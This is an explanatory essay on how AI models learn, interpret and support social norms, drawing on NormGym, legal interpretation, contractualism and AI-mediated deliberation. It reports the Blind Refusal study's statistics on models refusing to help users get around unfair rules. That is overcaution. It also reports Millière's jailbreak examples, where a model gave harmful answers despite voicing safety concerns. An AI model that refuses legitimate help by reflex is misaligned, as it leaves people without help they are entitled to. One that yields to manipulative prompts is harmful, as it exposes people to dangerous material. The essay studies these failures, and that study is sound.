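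Agents can violate the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the offender for one turn. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20. During its 200 turns in the café, the newcomer updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is.

Li and colleagues then froze this statement and tested the newcomer in new episodes, half in the café and half in another layout, such as a bank or library. They arranged every test so that the shortest route would break the norm. An agent could avoid violations by not moving, so their main measure, joint success, counts only episodes in which the agent reaches both goals without a violation.

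| Player | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm stated | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human run for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five-sixths of its failures in the café, so most of its difficulty was in finding the norm. Scores fell only modestly in new layouts, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a safe route through one room. Four smaller open models had joint success rates between 0 and 3.3 percent in the café.

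For the human figure, Li and colleagues kept only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so an average of four people tried each one. If each attempt had an independent 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 88 percent of the time. The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure shows that people can solve most of these tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted to establish.

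The models also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.7 percent of the café tests about queueing, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about sharing seats, doors and space, with 48.5 percent compared with 30.3 percent for Claude Opus 5. A single score for normative competence does not show these differences, and a different mix of norms could have reversed the ranking.

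Simple trial and error did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained separate reinforcement-learning agents on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, the agents reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, the better of two designs had a joint success rate of 12.7 percent, and its agents only waited in about a fifth of the test episodes.

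### Learning from other people's mistakes

Newcomers avoid many penalties by watching what happens to others, but the models in NormGym learned little this way. Their beliefs became more accurate mainly after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. By contrast, the newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard learned from compliance alone, by Bayesian inference. Most human participants in NormGym said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

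In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between turns 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty. Agents in this world receive a red cross for every violation, so one unpenalized move was enough to refute the belief. The model gave it up only when it received a penalty itself.

The prompts may explain part of this pattern. According to the paper's appendix, they stated the newcomer's own penalties in text, while crosses on other agents appeared in the picture of the scene. The record of recent turns included whether the newcomer had received a penalty, but the appendix doesn't list other agents' penalties as part of that record. A model could have ignored evidence about others partly because the set-up made it harder to see and remember. This would not explain the 173 moves, since the prompts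 gave the other agents' positions as text.

The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 turns and then made little progress, although they continued to receive penalties. They also inferred rules that did not exist. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the rules in each model's final statement, it classified 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's as having no basis in the norm. For example, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added areas that agents supposedly had to keep clear. Some of these extra rules may not have lowered its score, because an agent can usually avoid an area without missing its goal.

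Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 norms. They tested it on 17 others of the same four types. Before training, its joint success rate on those 17 was zero. Training it to choose permissible actions raised the rate to 2.0 percent, and training it to judge other agents' moves left the rate at zero. Training it on both raised the rate to 13.7 percent, or 7 of 51 test episodes.

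The trained models improved much more on the exercises themselves. After practice at judging moves, the model correctly judged whether another agent's move broke an unfamiliar norm 79.9 percent of the time, up from 53.4 percent. But in the café, the trained models still barely changed their beliefs when they saw what happened to others. Judging a move from a history collected by someone else is apparently easier than forming and revising a belief over 200 turns. The experiment used one small model, so a larger one might benefit more.

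### Two findings about imitation

Li and colleagues also checked whether success in the café came from copying other agents. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The other agents all left through the same door if the norm concerned the timing or direction of movement, and paused after every move if it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect record on six of the eight norms, and Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain its success. Wynn and colleagues, however, conclude that current models mostly imitate.

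The two papers partly disagree because they measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, harmful or not. In Li and colleagues' café, an agent that copied the pauses would usually arrive late without breaking any norm, and would still count as successful. By that standard, a newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' test that wrote "velmish" next to the required lightning bolt would succeed too. Li and colleagues also read the model's stated beliefs, and report that it never mistook the habit for the norm. However, it sometimes drew other rules from the habit. The model did worse on two norms, each of which banned a particular door, and on one of them it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

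The experiment covered only eight norms, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, and left out the other 42. The model therefore probably had strong evidence for the right answer before the habit appeared, and a habit is more likely to mislead a model that is still unsure.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also a stronger model than those in the debate modules. Its problem was easier in one respect, because the red cross appears straight after the offending move, which leaves few possible causes. A refusal in the debate comes after a whole message, and any word, symbol or layout feature could have caused it. On the other hand, all the café agents shared the distracting habit, which made it look more like a norm than one member's odd way of writing.

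The café results also count against the claim that a model needs a separate normative module. Li and colleagues gave their models a short memory and asked them to keep a written guess about the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in more than half the tests without a module. It may be enough to tell a strong model that there is a norm to find and have it keep track of its guesses. Someone could test this by running the same model through both experiments, with and without that hint.

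### What the tests leave out

The evidence on unfamiliar norms is still limited. Both papers are recent preprints, Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek co-wrote both, and no other group appears to have repeated either experiment. The tests of familiar norms come from separate groups, but they can't show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar one.

Norms would be harder to learn in real communities. In both experiments, the norm stays fixed, the other agents are programs already set up to enforce it, and every violation has a consequence. Someone who breaks a norm in an office may get no reaction for weeks, or a cool greeting from one colleague who might just be tired. But many real norms serve a recognisable purpose or resemble norms elsewhere, which gives newcomers a clue that arbitrary norms lack. A model with broad knowledge could therefore guess them sooner than it could guess the shape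 of an invented queue.

The tests also do not measure normative compliance. An agent loses points or access to the discussion for every violation, so one that only wanted to avoid penalties would do as well as one that accepted the norm. In the café, the newcomer also cannot sanction others, because it can only move or wait.

Finally, the norms are never ambiguous. A program can determine whether a message contains "plok" or an agent has used the wrong door. By contrast, a newcomer to Hart's park could learn the rule against vehicles perfectly and still not know whether it covers a child's electric car.

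## Reasoning from general norms to particular cases

A person can know a rule well and still not know what it requires in a particular case. Suppose five people at a deli are waiting to order sandwiches from the only cashier, and a customer already eating lunch wants more tap water. Everyone there agrees that people should wait their turn, but they may still not know whether she can go straight to the counter and ask for water.

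In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) think that she usually may, but that a customer who wants to buy another soda probably may not, even though he might hold up the line for just as long. They presented both cases to online participants, along with 23 other cases set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. After they excluded people who failed an attention check, 301 participants remained.

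The participants answered yes or no, and the share who said yes varied by degrees from case to case. If people simply applied a rule against cutting in line, nearly everyone would have said no every time. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule with an exception for anyone who doesn't want the main service, which at the deli is buying something. That rule would have split the cases into two clear groups, but the answers didn't split that way. People evidently have a more flexible way of getting from the general norm to a verdict.

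### Predicting a verdict by exchanging reasons

According to Hadfield, the customer has to predict how the group will classify what she does, and groups classify conduct largely by arguing about it. In one of Hadfield's examples, colleagues discuss whether it was acceptable for someone to leave the milk out in the office kitchen.

Hadfield draws on *The Enigma of Reason*, in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to help people trust one another and coordinate. On their view, people often act first and find a justification afterwards, because they expect someone to ask for one. Hadfield imagines a forager who has to explain to the rest of the camp why he has not picked any berries. His first excuse will probably be weak and self-serving, since most excuses go unchallenged. But people also learn to criticise each other's reasons, and groups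 that do so make better decisions.

Groups also have norms about which arguments are acceptable. Hadfield calls these meta-norms. Law students learn to show that a claim fits earlier judgments or explain why it departs from them. They also learn to cite authoritative sources, and not to argue the opposite of what they argued last week just because it now suits them. Other communities accept different arguments, and Hadfield thinks this is true even of the sciences.

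At the deli, the customer expects someone to point out that there is a line, and she is ready to answer that she only wants some water. She knows that being in a hurry would be a bad excuse, because the others are in a hurry too. She draws on what she knows about how people like these have judged such cases and which excuses they accept, rehearses the exchange, and predicts their verdict.

Hadfield contrasts this with deducing the answer from principles. Principles can inform a forecast, but phrases such as "due process" must be very general to last, so someone has to decide what they cover. She concludes that a constitution makes little sense without institutions that settle who may argue, what counts as evidence and what happens when nine judges disagree.

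Her account combines predicting a verdict with offering reasons to influence it, and an agent could do one without the other. If the people in line have never thought about water, there may be no settled classification to predict, and the customer's excuse may become the deli's practice. An agent that could only predict would then have nothing to contribute. It would need some way of finding reasons that the others might accept.

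### Consulting a written text

Suppose the deli uses an AI system at the counter, and the owner has instructed it to serve customers in the order they arrive. The system could reason from that instruction. In deliberative alignment, a training method that OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about its developer's specification before it answers. A model first writes sample answers with access to the relevant text, and another model grades how well they follow it. The developer then trains the model on the best samples without showing it the text, so that it learns to recall the relevant passages itself. Other systems look up the text as they work, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Hadfield co-wrote.

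Given the text and the request, the model finds the relevant passages, reasons about how they apply, and produces an answer that should conform to them. The method's main advantage is that the owner can then compare the answer with a sentence he wrote.

The owner's sentence doesn't settle the case of the water. The customer arrived before everyone now in line, and it is unclear whether filling a cup counts as serving her. Hart called this open texture. The owner could add an exception for water, but he would soon need others for napkins, dropped spoons and a diabetic who urgently needs sugar.

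In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks a specification now has to resemble a guide to life more than a content policy, because nobody can write a rule for every situation an AI agent will meet. He notes that Anthropic replaced its first, rather miscellaneous constitution for its Claude models with a far more ambitious document. Such a document might include instructions to treat people fairly and use good judgment. The deli's system could then give the customer her water, but the owner would find its answer harder to check because most of the reasoning would come from the model.

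### Interpreting the text as a court would

Lawyers have long had to apply texts to cases the drafters did not foresee, and Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting their methods for AI systems. A system would consider the text along with earlier decisions and accepted rules of interpretation, work out which reading these materials best support, and give a verdict with its reasons.

It might begin with precedent. Last week the cashier replaced a diner's dropped spoon without making him wait. The water is like the spoon because both go with a meal the customer has already bought, whereas a soda is a new purchase.

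The system could also use canons, which are standard rules for reading legal texts. Suppose a sign tells customers to wait in line except to get napkins or cutlery. Under one canon, a list of exceptions implies there are no others, so a customer who wants water has to wait. If the list ended with "and similar items", a different canon would extend it to things of the same kind, which might well include water.

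Finally, the system could interpret the rule according to its purpose. If the line exists to share the cashier's time fairly among people placing orders, a quick refill does little harm. If it exists to protect the cashier from interruptions, the customer should wait. Dworkin's search for the principle that best justifies past practice is a more ambitious version of this approach.

Legal methods therefore narrow the choice and make it explicit, but someone still has to decide which precedent is closest and which purpose matters most. Kolt and colleagues say designers must choose between options such as textualism, which stays close to a rule's words, and purposivism, which looks to its aim. Citing He and colleagues (2025), they suggest that canons and other methods of statutory interpretation could reduce the ambiguity of principles such as those in Anthropic's constitutional training. But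 they think AI systems cannot yet make the complex judgments that reasoning from precedent or from principles of justice requires.

Kolt and colleagues also discuss using the law as a standard for AI systems. A law-following system obeys the rules that would bind a human in its position, so it makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product, whether or not fraud law applies to machines. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey covers, propose changing the law to impose duties on AI systems. Designers would have to decide whose law applies, since the developer, the servers, the user and the people affected may be in different countries. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound on acceptable conduct. Legal alignment is unlikely to help with the water example, because few legislatures regulate who may skip a line at a deli.

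### Asking what everyone could accept

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that look for principles people with different views could agree on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends it for AI systems because it prevents one party from imposing its values on the rest. Ideally, everyone affected would deliberate through a fair process. This is impractical for minor decisions, so the paper proposes that AI systems approximate the result, balancing accuracy against the time and computation available.

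The system takes as inputs the people affected, their interests and a limit on effort. It estimates what these people would agree to, using a method that suits the stakes, and produces a principle or verdict that they could be expected to endorse.

Awad and colleagues studied universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. This is much simpler than negotiating but slower than applying a rule. They class it as a kind of agreement-based reasoning because it reveals whether someone is claiming a privilege that she could not grant to everyone else.

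It can also explain why water and soda differ. Suppose each takes the cashier ten seconds, and five people an hour want a water refill while forty want a soda. If everyone who wanted water skipped the line, the people waiting would lose 50 seconds of the cashier's time each hour, compared with nearly seven minutes if everyone who wanted a soda did the same. The answer for water would change on a very hot day, when 120 refills would take twenty minutes of the hour.

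Participants rated how each act of cutting would affect the cutter, people at different points in the line, and the line as a whole. They also rated how things would go if everyone in the same situation cut in. This last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts.

This is consistent with people using universalization, but it does not show that they did. They may have reached a verdict some other way and then rated the effects to match. Half of them rated the effects before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and Awad and colleagues found no significant effect of order in any of the 25 cases. The researchers conjecture that people had already considered the effects when they made their judgments. But the same result would follow if people judged by intuition and thinking about the effects made no difference.

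*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses similar cases to explore how language models make moral judgments. It breaks each case into smaller questions, such as how much worse off the first person in line would be and whether the person cutting in had already waited once. This is useful because a model that gives the right verdict but gets these facts wrong can't have derived its verdict from those facts.

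Contractualist reasoning can also conflict with an accurate forecast. Suppose the deli's regulars let their friends cut in line but scold anyone else who does. Hadfield's forecaster would expect them to scold a stranger who cut in to ask for water. A contractualist would conclude that she may cut in anyway, because strangers would not accept the regulars' practice in a fair discussion.

### Completing a learned pattern

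Most people at a deli probably do none of this reasoning. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that appropriate behaviour is usually automatic. People talk more quietly indoors without deciding to, and they quickly notice violations. Leibo and colleagues explain this by treating the human mind as something like a language model, which continues a pattern it has learned.

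Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, set the idea out formally. A person begins with an observation o, such as an empty cup and five people in line. She adds relevant memories and the answers to questions that she puts to herself, z⁽¹⁾ to z⁽ᴷ⁾. She generates each answer in light of everything before it:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)).

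φₖ turns what she has so far into a prompt, and p is the trained network, which gives a probability for each possible continuation. The last continuation is her action. For social conduct, Leibo and colleagues emphasise three questions from earlier work on organisations: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The customer recognises a casual lunch place, thinks of herself as a paying diner, and steps up to the side of the counter with her cup, all without calculating a payoff.

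Memories can change the outcome. In an example from the 2026 paper, Alice likes apples, but she will probably eat a banana if she remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him. A remembered ban on eating apples would affect her in many more situations. She needs no memory to avoid eating a plate, because her training covers that. The deli's sign would also influence the customer through memory, but a norm that nobody can state precisely, such as how close to stand to the counter, is part of the trained network.

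Pattern completion can also include the other procedures. If people like the customer usually ask what would happen if everyone did the same, she will ask that too. Leibo and colleagues even treat calculating costs and benefits as a practice that people learn is appropriate in certain settings. They conclude in their 2024 paper that a designer can tell a cleaning robot based on a language model to behave as a human janitor would, so that it throws away a sweet wrapper but keeps a lost phone.

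The theory explains why people often cannot justify verdicts they reach easily, but it is less informative about any particular case. A network that assigns probabilities to actions could produce the mixed answers in the queue study, but it could also produce almost any other mixture. Leibo and colleagues consider their theory simpler than accounts such as Hadfield and Weingast's because the modeller does not have to choose payoffs. But the modeller has to assume a trained network instead, which contains far more unexplained detail than a few payoffs.

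Any of these methods can support giving the diner her water on an ordinary day. They are more likely to lead to different answers about a passer-by who has bought nothing and wants a free cup. An instruction about customers may not cover him, and the precedent of the spoon concerned someone who had paid for a meal. If every thirsty passer-by came in, the cashier might have little time for anyone else. The learned pattern will depend on how people in that town usually treat strangers. Predicting the group's verdict, as Hadfield proposes, requires knowing which of these considerations the group takes seriously.

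### When norms conflict

Language models face sharper conflicts than the one at the deli. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but for some requests, being helpful conflicts with being harmless. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that models do not reason through such conflicts. In his view, training on people's preferences only gives a model dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt. When two dispositions clash, the wording of the prompt determines which one the model follows, and malicious users can exploit this.

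Millière compares the model to an employee who gets an urgent request for protected files from someone claiming to be a colleague. She may give in, especially if she is tired or rushed, but she can also stop to consider what harm each choice could do and whether she can help more safely. He thinks a model that deliberated like this would have to detect the conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, resolve the conflict on principle and then act on its conclusion.

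Millière tested DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of his examples, the reasoning included a safety concern, but the model gave a harmful answer anyway. In others, the model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning about whether to provide the harmful material already contained that material. He concludes that the written reasoning had little effect on what the model did.

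A few successful attacks show that this can happen, but not how often. Millière did not give the same prompts to people, and he acknowledges that humans also fall for such manipulation. He reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, resisted attacks better than GPT-4 on a standard test. R1 is now several generations old, so his examples are weak evidence about current models.

Lazar is more optimistic about newer models, which he believes are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. His group gave models 1,000 short written cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant facts. The models picked out much the same facts when the researchers added irrelevant details or embedded the case in a long chat.

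Lazar also disputes the low scores of models on MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing moral dilemmas. The best models met about 60 to 70 percent of these criteria. Lazar and a colleague suspected the comparison was unfair because the philosophers and the models had worked from different instructions. When they gave models the philosophers' instructions and asked them to write criteria, scores rose to as much as 89 percent.

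These results count against the idea that models cannot recognise moral considerations. They are less relevant to Millière's main complaint, that models fail to act on the considerations they recognise. Lazar distinguishes understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied understanding. He also co-authored Kolt and colleagues' survey, which takes a more cautious view of what AI systems can do, so experts have not settled the matter.

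### Finding fault with a rule and refusing anyway

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) provides more evidence about the gap between understanding and action. It examines what models do when someone asks for help getting around a bad rule. Its 1,290 invented cases include rules from governments, employers, landlords, schools and housing associations. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule. In others the rule was absurd or unfair, the rule was applied unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Control cases involved sound rules that were fairly applied.

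They sent the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A separate model then judged whether each response gave the user practical help. Of 19,430 responses about bad rules, 75.4 percent gave no practical help. This figure includes sympathetic replies that offered alternatives or general information but no way around the rule. The models helped with 24.6 percent of the requests about bad rules and 4.2 percent of those about sound ones, so they distinguished between the two kinds of rule to some extent.

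The models failed to help 59.6 percent of the time even when Pattison and colleagues set aside the many requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, so the danger doesn't explain all the refusals. Grok 4 helped people evade bad rules most often, in 58 percent of cases, but it also helped them evade sound rules in a third of cases. Reasoning before answering made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7 percent of requests about bad rules with reasoning and 9.9 percent without it.

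In 57.5 percent of the responses about bad rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The published percentages imply that models helped about 26 percent of the time when they discussed this and 23 percent when they did not. The difference would probably be much larger if these discussions had guided the decision to help.

That small difference is suggestive, but it may have other explanations. It is an average across very different models, which could hide a stronger connection within one family. The judging model also counted a response as discussing the problem even if it concluded that the rule was sound, and human reviewers thought the model reported such discussions too often. A refusal can also follow from good reasoning. A lawyer may agree that a rule is absurd and still advise her client to challenge it openly, because he could lose his home if he were caught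 breaking it. Pattison and colleagues required every user in their cases to ask for a way around the rule, so a model that advised an open challenge instead counted as unhelpful.

### Whether the stated reason has to be the real one

A persuasive reason is therefore poor evidence of what produced a verdict. Lazar points out that current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question. In some of Millière's examples, a model raised sound concerns but still gave a harmful answer, and the models in *Blind Refusal* often criticised a rule without helping the user get around it. People's reasons are hardly better evidence if Mercier and Sperber are right that people find many of them only after they have acted.

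When people settle a single case in public, it matters less whether the stated reason is the speaker's real motive. The customer at the deli may say she only wants water when her real motive is that she hates waiting. The people in line can still assess the reason she gave. They can see that her cup is empty, remember the diner with the spoon, and decide whether wanting water is a good enough excuse. If they accept it, the next customer can use it too, whatever the first customer's motive was.

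Her motive matters more when others have to rely on what she will do next. If she gets to the front and orders a sandwich, the people who let her pass will regret it. The motive of whoever gives the verdicts matters for the same reason. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, published reasons are valuable because buyers can use them to predict later decisions. Suppose the deli's AI system lets one customer skip the line because a refill takes only ten seconds, then makes another wait for a spoon that would take five. The first explanation sounds sensible, but nobody could have used it to predict the second decision.

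Developers can test for this by varying the case. If the time really matters, the verdict should change when the refill takes five minutes and stay the same when the customer wears a different coat. A person would soon tire of such questions, but a developer can put thousands of variations to a model.

Lazar's group did something similar with models' preferences. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ordering each set by how much of some good or bad feature an outcome has, and had models choose repeatedly between these statements and unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the better the outcome it describes. On the group's measure, a model not yet trained in how to behave scored 10 percent, while the best models scored between 70 and 80 percent. The choices were artificial, and Lazar does not claim that they predict conduct. But he argues that when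 a model's judgments are coherent, people can be more confident that its justifications reflect what actually drives its decisions.

Coherence of this kind is probably enough for most shared reasoning, because other people need verdicts that follow from the stated reasons and have no direct use for the model's inner workings. It is not enough in untested cases, where it matters whether the stated reason produced the verdict. A system might apply its stated reason in every case anyone has tried and follow some other consideration in the rest.

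Other people also need to see the reasons to challenge them. Pattison and colleagues observe that people have long looked for advice about bad rules in public forums, where questions and answers accumulate in an archive anyone can consult. Someone who asks a model in private may be the only person who reads its reasons, and she cannot tell whether it gave another user the opposite advice.

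## Whether AI systems can support a community's norms

A community could run a public service that gives everyone, including AI agents, the same answer about its rules, instead of leaving people to ask AI systems in private. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose such services in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI systems might also help people agree on what a rule should be, and help enforce it by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks it.

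### Answering agents' questions

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the proposed bodies Model Specification Institutions. The first step in setting one up is to choose its members, who might form citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries. Democratic procedures would determine who serves, much as the law governs how jurors are selected. AI developers already consult the public about how their models should behave, but they choose the participants themselves.

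The members then deliberate and write a model specification. Because the specification will be general, the institution also produces examples of compliant conduct and a reward model that scores conduct by the same standard. Finally, the institution runs or supports an online service that an agent can query while it works. The service either puts the question to a human jury or predicts how a jury would answer, and the institution regularly checks these predictions against real juries' decisions.

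Developers could train their models with the examples or the reward model, or have them reason about the text, as in deliberative alignment. An agent that learned only from the examples would not have information about decisions made since its training, but the online service could provide even a decision made that morning.

A trade association of retailers might run the institution for the retailer's purchasing agent. The institution's specification could commit members to using agents that ignore political pressure when they choose suppliers. That commitment would not settle what to do when an official alleges unfair labour practices, so the agent would have to ask the institution's service. Suppose a jury has decided that agents may drop a supplier if a court or regulator has found a violation, but not if an official has only alleged one. The service tells the agent about this decision,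 the agent finds no such ruling, and it keeps buying from the supplier. Other agents that get similar messages can rely on the same decision.

A state could run its own service for AI agents to consult on matters it doesn't leave to individual companies. If a supplier demands payment of a court-ordered debt, an agent could ask the service whether a valid order exists. Licensed lawyers could help the service predict how the law would classify less certain conduct, such as choosing a supplier who offers to file a false report. The state could also require agents to respect these limits, as it requires banks to refuse services to people engaged in crime.

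Juries are slow, so the service would have to predict most of its answers. Suppose agents send it 1,000 questions a day, and a jury of twelve needs fifteen minutes for each. Answering them all would take 3,000 juror-hours a day, while hearing only ten would take 30. But if the predictions were right 95 percent of the time, the service would still give about 50 wrong answers a day. Juries that checked ten random predictions a day would find no mistakes on about 60 percent of days, so the institution would need many days of checks to estimate the error rate.

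Revising the specification could take far longer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. A service that answers within a second could still be applying a standard that the community rejected years earlier.

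Powerful groups could also capture the institution. A trade association answers to retailers, so suppliers might have no say in rules that decide whether they keep their customers. Because membership is voluntary, retailers could join whichever association had the least demanding rules. Hadfield and Weingast's model needs a single common logic, and rival institutions would bring back the disagreement that this logic is supposed to remove. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that political slogans can capture systems that rely on written values. Decided cases would give a vague phrase a more definite meaning, but anyone who gained control of the examples or the reward model could change the conduct of every agent that depended on them.

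Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell present the institutions as a research agenda and do not report testing one. The closest evidence comes from simulations such as *Altared Environments*, in which agents earned more when they could consult a visible authority. These simulations can't show whether companies would subscribe to a real institution, or follow its answers when that would lose them money. The proposal seems most practical for questions such as whether a court order exists, because the answer is easy to find and check. It is less certain to work where people still disagree about what the rule should be.

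### Helping people agree on a rule

A panel can't write a specification until its members agree on something. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to help groups reach agreement. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree.

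Participants worked in small groups, typically of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a short opinion, and the machine drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground. The participants ranked these statements, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised statements. They then chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

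The machine consists of two language models. One generates many candidate statements, and the other predicts from each member's written opinion how that member would rank them. The machine uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, this election contributed more to participants' approval than any other part of the system did.

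The election's counting method stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer either of two nearly identical statements to a third. If each member had a single vote, those three members might split two to one, and the third statement would tie for first with two votes. When members rank all three statements, each of the similar ones beats the third by three to two.

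To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage is modest, since the mediators were amateurs and it could choose among many drafts. Its speed may matter more in practice, because it took seconds and people took several minutes.

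Groups that used the machine also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. In the main experiments, average agreement rose by about 8 points, which is equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in roughly one of every five discussions. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

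The text of the statements suggests that the machine did not produce agreement by favouring the majority. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions the same weight, and that the revised statements gave them 36 percent. Participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time, but their own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

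In total, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part, most of them recruited through an online platform. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the country, and got similar results. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment yet. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That experiment did not assess the quality of any AI-written text.

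Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that designers could prompt the machine to describe where a group disagrees. That could meet part of the objection, but it would not address the fact that participants never speak to each other, which *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes in its assessment of the system.

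Agreeing on a statement also does not make it a norm. Most of the example questions concerned government policy, so the answers did not classify anyone's conduct. If the residents of a street used the machine to agree that nobody should mow a lawn before nine on Sundays, their statement would classify conduct. If they then published how many of them endorsed it, each resident would know what the others think people should do, but not whether anyone would complain to someone who mows at eight.

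Endorsing a statement is easier than enforcing it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a resident will help enforce the rule only if the protection it gives her is worth the effort. Someone who sleeps late every Sunday might complain, but someone who is always out by eight might do nothing, even after endorsing the same statement.

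To enforce a norm, people also need some idea of who will back them up. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That side matters for enforcement too, because residents who have discussed the mowing face to face can judge which neighbours feel strongly about it. Researchers could test the difference by having some groups write a rule for a shared resource with the Habermas Machine's help and others write one in conversation, then letting the members pay to penalise violators. The Habermas Machine experiments ended with a survey, so they measured what people endorsed but not what they would have enforced.

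### Refusing to deal with violators

An AI agent could do some of the enforcement itself. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think it must, because otherwise firms that break the law will lose less business as AI agents replace human trading partners.

The threat of losing customers deters a supplier less as AI agents that never leave handle more of the trade. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $1 million a year and could save $60,000 by defying a court order that no official will enforce. If customers who account for 10 percent of its profit would respond by leaving for a year, it would lose $100,000, so it obeys. Now suppose agents do half of the purchasing, replacing half of the customers who would leave and half of those who would stay. The supplier would lose only $50,000, so defying the order would leave it $10,000 better off. In this example, defiance becomes profitable once agents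 handle more than 40 percent of the trade.

The argument assumes that human buyers often refuse to deal with such suppliers. If purchasing managers rarely give up a good price because a supplier ignored a court, replacing them with agents that disregard such conduct changes little. The argument also matters less where officials reliably collect court-ordered debts. It seems strongest in trades where enforcement already depends heavily on a firm's reputation.

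Agents that do punish violators can punish the wrong people. In one of Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's scenarios, many people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes. An agent that dropped the supplier over these accusations might ruin an innocent firm. In another version, a lower court has found the supplier guilty, but the finding might be overturned on appeal. In a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for non-payment, so dropping it would punish an opinion.

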